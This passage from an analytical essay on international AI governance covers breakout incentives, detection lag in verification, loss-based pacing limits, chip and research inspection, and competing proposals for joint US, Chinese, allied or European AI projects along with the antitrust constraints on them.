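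Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A leader that learns its lead is only 0.1 will cut its safety level further. This is a reason not to publish capability measurements while no limit is in force. Compliance checks need not create the same problem, because an inspector could confirm that a rival had kept a promise without revealing how good its models were.

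### What a breakout could win

In a breakout, one side suddenly breaks an agreement to win a decisive lead before anyone can respond. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs but let countries keep their AI chips to run existing models. They acknowledge that letting countries keep the chips might leave too little time to stop one that ignored the treaty. If countries decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI.

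The value of a head start depends on whether AI progress speeds up further progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more AI research, which produces better models. Davidson considers METR's findings at Anthropic strong evidence that AI will fully automate this research sooner than he expected, and more moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A three-month head start is worth half a generation of models if each generation takes six months, but three generations if each takes one month. If progress stayed gradual, rivals could match a cheater's gains, as Katzke and Futerman expect, and a breakout would gain the cheater much less.

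### How quickly the others must find out

In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation holds if δ^L ≥ 1 − *a*/*d*. Here *a* is the monthly reward for keeping the agreement, *d* is the monthly reward for cheating until detection, δ is the discount factor and *L* is the number of months detection takes.

To apply the formula to AI, let *a* be 1. A cheat gets the same 1 plus an extra gain that grows with the size of the step and the speed of progress. Let *S* be the extra monthly gain from cheating at the 2025 pace of progress, and let *v* be the current pace as a multiple of that. A bigger concession by the honest side means a larger *S*. Since *d* = 1 + *Sv*, the largest step that is still safe is

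*S* = δ^L / (*v*(1 − δ^L))

The table uses a monthly discount factor of 0.98, at which a reward one year away is worth 78% of the same reward today.

| Months before discovery | Largest safe step at the 2025 pace | At twice that pace | At seven times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

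Doubling the pace of AI progress halves the largest safe step. If a step is just safe at the 2025 pace when cheating is discovered after 12 months, the same step would require discovery within about six months at twice that pace, and within about two months at seven times. Inspectors would have to detect cheating faster just to keep existing commitments safe, even before the rivals made larger ones.

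These figures assume that a cheater gets nothing after discovery. If it still gets half the benefit of cooperation, every figure in the table halves. After a successful breakout, it would get at least the full benefit, so no step would be safe.

Two years is a realistic lag for some checks. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) studies how monitoring electricity use could help expose secret AI computing, and aims at discovery within two years, partly because the results of a secret training run lose value as the field advances. Faster progress therefore makes a one-time advantage from cheating lose value sooner, which partly offsets the effect in the table. This does not help against a cheater who keeps training in secret or uses each model to build the next.

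### What the fall in pretraining loss does and doesn't show

The factor of seven in the table comes from METR's analysis of the pretraining loss data that OpenAI released in November 2026. A lower loss means a model predicts unseen text better. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a two-part trend line to the data. On that line, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give multiples from about four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures," 2026).

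This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four capability measures from around the time that reasoning models appeared, and most of this would not have shown up in OpenAI's loss.

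The mismatch reversed in 2026. Loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that broad capability indices from Epoch AI and METR show no matching break in trend. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs to solve problems, which affects the indices but not loss. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation for the faster fall in loss, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. If this is right, loss may not keep falling at the same rate.

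The column for seven times the 2025 pace is therefore best read as a stress test. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is more directly about capabilities, but it is also uncertain and covers a different company.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies use loss as a common measure for safety standards. Each company would promise not to cross a shared limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve, and Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind."

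Companies could easily satisfy a limit on loss alone without slowing down. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. The two companies also measured loss on different data, so nobody can compare their figures directly. An outside evaluator could test both companies' models on the same secret sample, but would still need another measure for what happens after pretraining.

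### What inspectors could check

The table covers five promises that rivals might make. For each, it gives the most plausible checks, how close those checks are to being usable, what they would reveal and where they are weakest.

| Promise | Possible checks | Readiness | What a rival might learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare all chips and data centers | Sales records, inspections, satellite images, electricity data | Inspections could begin now | How much computing power a country has, and where | Undeclared chips and sites |
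| Limit the size of training runs | Records of chip use, partial reruns, power and network sensors | Mostly designs and early tests | Code and data, unless the check protects them | Little testing against a state that wants to deceive |
| Limit the use of AI in AI research | Usage records, interviews, outside evaluators | People could start now; technical tools are immature | What the researchers are working on | Research use resembles other use |
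| Stop work on certain algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Familiar methods of unknown effectiveness | Possibly the algorithms themselves | Ideas leave little physical evidence |
| Follow agreed safety practices | Tests on a confirmed copy of the model, outside evaluators | Works between willing companies, but not yet between rival states | The model's weaknesses | Tests cannot yet establish that a model is safe |

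Chips are the easiest to count because they are expensive, specialized and made through a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. An agreement that covered only very large sites would be much easier to check because such sites are hard to hide.

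Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are computing. The draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for anything above 10²². To check this, a data center could record how it used its chips, and inspectors could repeat some of the work on computers that both sides trusted, though no such jointly trusted facility exists yet. They would then calculate whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run.

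Automatic detection may be less reliable in practice than its reported accuracy suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operators cooperated. Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be training runs. Inspectors would need another way to check the flagged jobs without seeing a rival's confidential work.

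Other tools are at an earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip to check whether the chip is doing what its owner says. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data center's network traffic for later checking, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

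Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining six kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors for signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They believe states could eventually be confident in such a system. Until researchers make substantial progress, however, they think a determined state could probably get around the technical parts.

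Several weak checks can together be useful. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a breach in any year, together they would have a 66% chance of exposing it within a year, and about 12% of breaches would go undetected for more than two years. Adding three equally good technical checks would raise the yearly chance to 88%. In reality the checks would sometimes fail together, since a government that frightened its scientists into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

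Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is an example of a limit on AI in research. Sensors would do little to verify this limit, because a model writing code for an AI experiment does much the same computing as one writing code for a customer. Verification requires knowing who is using the model and for what, so it depends on embedded evaluators or on employees willing to report a breach.

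Rivals could check safety tests without exchanging models. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that run only code both sides have approved, so that neither sees the other's data. These chips could also confirm that the model being tested is the one the company uses. However, current chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state. The science of testing is a bigger limitation, since even an honest test can miss a dangerous ability. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules in general, that proving a country followed a rule does not show the rule made anyone safer.

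### Why research is harder to limit than hardware

Limits on hardware become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run at their lower threshold of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations at the start. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the thresholds and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, although its drafters say they are not excited about doing so.

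Progress in algorithms is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. If progress were steady, inspectors could see that an agreement was weakening and adjust it, but they would have no warning of a secret discovery of this size.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for verification. Because research is difficult to observe directly, they focus on the people and equipment it needs. They are meant to find secret projects, monitor high-risk organizations, check what declared chips are doing or limit the spread of AI technology. Scher and colleagues think this approach is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviewing that many people is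 possible, but if AI systems do a growing share of the research, the number of human experts could become a poor guide to how much research is under way.

Compliance is also harder to define. An inspector can count chips and compare the total with an agreed number, but deciding whether an experiment belongs to a forbidden line of research takes judgment, and the two sides may disagree in good faith. A detailed list of forbidden methods would make those judgments easier, but anyone who read it would also learn which methods looked most promising.

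Inspecting AI research can reveal the knowledge a rival most wants. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. Khrushchev feared this in the test ban talks. An inspector who understood a company's best training method could pass it to a competitor without taking any documents.

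Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about superintelligence because they expect its development to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. There is reason to doubt this in 2026, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell general AI to the public, and each new product can be a step toward it. Katzke and Futerman also warn that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligent systems with less computing power or spread the work across several sites.

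A joint project would change what the partners have to check. They would no longer have to hide their shared methods from each other, but each would need assurance that no partner was using them in a secret project of its own. Since the partners would all start with the best algorithms, a secret project would need fewer chips than before, and the others would have less time to find it.

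## Proposed routes from first steps to a joint AI project

Researchers have published several plans for moving from today's race to some form of joint control over frontier AI. The plans differ on who should take part and on when, if ever, the partners should share control of the most capable models. The table compares five plans.

| Plan | Who joins | What members contribute | Who controls the best models | What happens to outsiders | What discourages a better model at home |
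|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged treaty | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Restraint, access for inspectors, information about chips | Whoever trained them, within the limits | Export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, attack | Monitoring of chips and research |
| Technology for restraint | A leader and a laggard | The leader's discoveries and the laggard's restraint | The leader | Not covered | The leader keeps one by design; a laggard that cheats gets no more technology |
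| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and Western companies | Money, chips, energy and staff | The US government | No access to the best chips | The project gets the best chips first |
| US–China laboratory | The United States and China | Staff, secrets, money and computing power | Each country has its own version | They compete with a richer laboratory | The joint laboratory is supposed to stay ahead |
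| Single world project | Any state that accepts a ban on rival projects | Researchers and enforcement of the ban | An international consortium | The ban applies to them too, and they get no advanced chips | The ban, which members check together |

### A treaty in six stages

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most gradual route. An appendix describes six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

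1. American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on AI and test ways to check how chips are being used.
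4. The limits take effect.
5. Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They apply the solutions and introduce superintelligence safely.

The first three stages would not limit what either country could build. The yearly reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities, hardware and location, but not its weights or algorithms. The talks and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 make up a small part of the second stage.

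The fourth stage is a much larger step because it is hard to undo. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. These rules protect members against a breakout, but they also give a hesitant government a reason to stop at the third stage.

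Members would then share control of the limits but not of the models. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that could amend the treaty by consensus. No country would gain access to a model it had not trained unless the owner allowed it. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored AI project might be one condition for lifting the limits, but they do not explain how to set one up in any of their six stages.

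### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. In the AI version, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research.

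Paying the laggard would work less well than sharing technology with it. The laggard could take a single large payment and resume racing. If the leader paid in installments, the laggard would eventually fall so far behind that the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that starts 12 months behind and makes no progress would be 36 months behind after two years. But if the leader keeps sharing everything it developed more than 12 months ago, the gap stays at 12 months and the laggard can still threaten to race.

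When the rewards for winning are high, a deal in this model requires a moderate gap between the leader and the laggard. A laggard that is far behind cannot put enough pressure on the leader to share, and one that is close presumably has too good a chance of winning to stop competing. Nobody knows whether China's lag of about seven months falls within the right range. However, Stafford and Trager found that such deals can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

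The nuclear record is encouraging. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, although American security guarantees also helped. Critics worry that civilian assistance spread weapons technology. This problem would be worse in AI, because a method that improves a commercial model may also improve a dangerous one.

Of the five plans, this bargain comes closest to a series of small reciprocal commitments, because the leader can make each new release of technology depend on continued restraint. But it leaves the leader in charge of the most capable models, so it would not produce a joint project.

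### How an agreement to limit AI might end

Countries that had agreed only on limits could still create a joint project before lifting them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers this as one of several ways to end the limits. In its scenario, China and the NATO countries have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. As the dangers recede, they raise the cap in small steps.

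Members could not fully reverse these increases. If they lowered the cap a year later, they would still have the models developers had trained in the meantime. Better algorithms and data would also let developers train more capable models under the same cap.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The deadline would put pressure on them to decide, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare for a faster race.

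A global AI project would be an easy condition to verify for lifting the limits, and it could spend more on safety without fear that a competitor would overtake it. But Finke doubts that governments would want to create an organization that might become powerful compared with any one of them. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could also keep the limits in force by staying out. His final recommendations do not include a global project.

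Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. He worries that a longer notice period would hold members back while a country outside the agreement caught up. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the notice period at 12 months, which would give the remaining members more time to protect themselves against the departing one. Finke also surveyed earlier agreements, including START and the Montreal Protocol, and found that they mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early, not how to recognize that the work is done.

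### An American project with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a route to a joint project that excludes China. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An international agency would then harmonize and monitor their rules, and a chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that did not take part. Finally, the United States, its allies and Western AI companies would build frontier AI together.

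The joint project would also start small. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one model. If this went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Later, chipmakers would sell their best products to the project first, perhaps exclusively, until competing developers had little choice but to join. Rival American companies would eventually pool their work, partly because of this pressure.

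Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and consult or merely notify its partners. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs and get limited access to the technology. An ally that disliked a decision could complain or leave, and the American government would have some reason to listen because it needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and other allied resources.

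This plan could sharpen the rivalry with China. Belfield writes that a rival with no hope of winning the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten cyberattacks, blockades or even strikes. He thinks including allies would reduce the danger, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a secret surprise attack. The project could also show adversaries redacted risk assessments, and might eventually host their inspectors.

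These assurances would come last, after earlier steps had kept advanced chips from China. By then, the allies would have built trust among themselves but given Beijing more reason to fear them. Belfield answers that the realistic alternatives are competing companies or a purely American project, and that China would find the American project more threatening. The comparison is reasonable, but a less threatening race would still not bring the two main rivals into one project.

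### Two plans that include both rivals

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. It suggests OpenAI and DeepSeek, with "OpenSeek" as a possible name. Both governments would direct their AI investments to the merged laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that cannot run many copies.

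Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI's civilian benefits are too large to give up. They argue that sharing suits AI better, since copying a model costs almost nothing and the country that is behind can catch up at once. A simple promise to share would not be credible, because either country could keep a better model secret. They therefore propose giving a joint laboratory so much talent and computing power that no secret project could overtake it.

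A jointly developed model would protect each partner better against outsiders than against the other partner. Suppose the shared model took 100 units of computing power to train. An outsider with equally good methods would need more than 100 units to beat it. But a partner with a copy of the weights could secretly spend another 10 units improving them and gain an advantage over the other. The joint laboratory would therefore need strict monitoring of both countries' data centers, even though Goldstein and Salib present it as a way around the credibility problem. They also propose no smaller steps that might lead two suspicious governments to a merger.

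*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) relies on a ban instead. The United States and a few other countries would first stop advanced AI development at home. Their bans would become the basis for a treaty creating the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Cloud companies would block training runs above a set size, and members would check each other's enforcement. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium and argues that a worldwide cap on computing power would let the consortium work without being drawn into a race.

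The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and make them provably safe before going further. Many countries could join the ban, but only a selected group of researchers would see the most advanced work. Member states would depend on a laboratory that most of them could not inspect, and would receive its results only after a safety review. They would share the benefits, such as new medicines and later the profits from automation.

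Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would accept such a plan. The plan asks the leading countries to stop frontier AI development before the laboratory exists, so their companies would lose their main business with no guarantee that the treaty would follow.

### What each partner would have to give up

Both plans require the leading developers to reveal secrets, which cannot be undone. If each side expected the other to take those secrets and leave at the last step, cooperation could fail at the earlier steps too. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of theft and espionage. For allies, he suggests letting users query a model without receiving its weights.

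Other designs would protect joint control of the hardware. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only when every party has approved it electronically, which gives each partner a veto. Scher and colleagues mention giving the United States and China switches to disable each other's clusters, or placing important hardware in a third country. As on the space station, a partner that left could not easily take the shared equipment with it, though its researchers would keep what they had learned.

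Unequal contributions cause a different problem. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and the leader has a 70% chance of winning. Racing also risks a disaster that would leave both sides with nothing, and a joint project would avoid that risk. If the partners share equally, the leader gets 50 from joining and 70 × (1 − *r*) from racing, where *r* is the risk of disaster. The leader prefers to join only when *r* is above 29%. The table shows how this threshold changes.

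| Leader's chance of winning | Risk at which it accepts an equal share | Risk at which it accepts a 60% share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 90% | 44% | 33% |

Giving the leader a larger share would make a merger easier for it to accept. But Goldstein and Salib want a roughly equal division so that neither country can dominate the other, and a larger American share would weaken that assurance for China.

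Investors also expect a return on what they have spent. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 and many AI executives hold much of their wealth in shares. He thinks nationalization would cost trillions of dollars or provoke years of lawsuits, so he would let companies profit from the joint project. This might satisfy investors if the project were among allies, but they would be harder to persuade to help a Chinese competitor. Even the OpenAI Charter's promise to assist a rival gives investors no share in the result.

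Another objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Belfield accepts that his plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, with less variety in research and more bureaucracy. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating the industry, and he wants oversight by Congress and the courts. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that on the current path, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence.

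These replies show that the current race is also dangerous, but not that a monopoly would be safer. People who disliked a monopoly's decisions would have no competing developer to turn to. The case for a single project therefore depends heavily on who could overrule its managers, and Belfield's plan gives that power mainly to one government.

### What companies may agree without a government

Competition law limits how far rival companies could go by themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors simply agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A private agreement to delay new models could fall into this category.

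Safety is not a reliable defense against antitrust claims. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because competitors cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

European law also covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. AI companies would say that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', served the public, but the case still shows that an agreement can be illegal even if it never mentions prices.

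Companies have more freedom to act separately. Each can publish its own safety policy, and they can jointly ask a government for rules. They can also exchange some safety findings if they don't discuss prices or product plans. But a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite a competitor to collude. Osgood's method depends on public invitations, so a company that followed it would need good legal advice.

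The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. American courts must weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harms, and a venture that registers with the government faces lower damages if it loses a lawsuit. A merger of all the leading developers would still be hard to defend because it would leave almost no competition. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defense against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety. Either option would make it easier for companies to agree on limits to the pace of development, but they would then depend on a government that may want them to race.

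### A European laboratory among followers

Pooling efforts is easier for partners who are behind in AI development. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative. They plan a nonprofit laboratory that will publish its research and look for breakthroughs beyond today's language models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls the laboratory the European Future AI Lab and expects it to open in the second quarter of 2027.

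The initiative will start with more than €1 billion. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), private partners including the chipmaker AMD have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The countries also plan to provide 100 million hours on AI chips a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. That is close to the 10,000 chips that Belfield estimates for a cluster of GPT-4's generation. Newer chips would do more in the same time, but the laboratory will still be small by the standards of late 2026.

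None of the seven countries has a lead to lose by sharing. The headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) gives an EU envoy's view of the time left. If each country had a 1% chance of reaching the frontier alone and all seven had a 14% chance together, an equal share of the joint project would be worth a 2% chance to each, twice what it would have alone. Sharing would be much less attractive to American and Chinese leaders.

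Open research also reduces the fear that a partner will take secrets and leave, and EU members already have common institutions and courts to settle disputes. The companies involved are not being asked to close competing projects. These conditions make the laboratory a useful test of whether governments can share money and computing power, though it would reveal little about whether rivals can give up an advantage.

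The initiative is also meant to make Europe more competitive. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, from Hürriyet Daily News, reports that eight European companies promised at the same Paris summit to work together on AI projects. President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race." If the laboratory succeeds, American and Chinese developers will have another competitor to consider before they agree to slow down.
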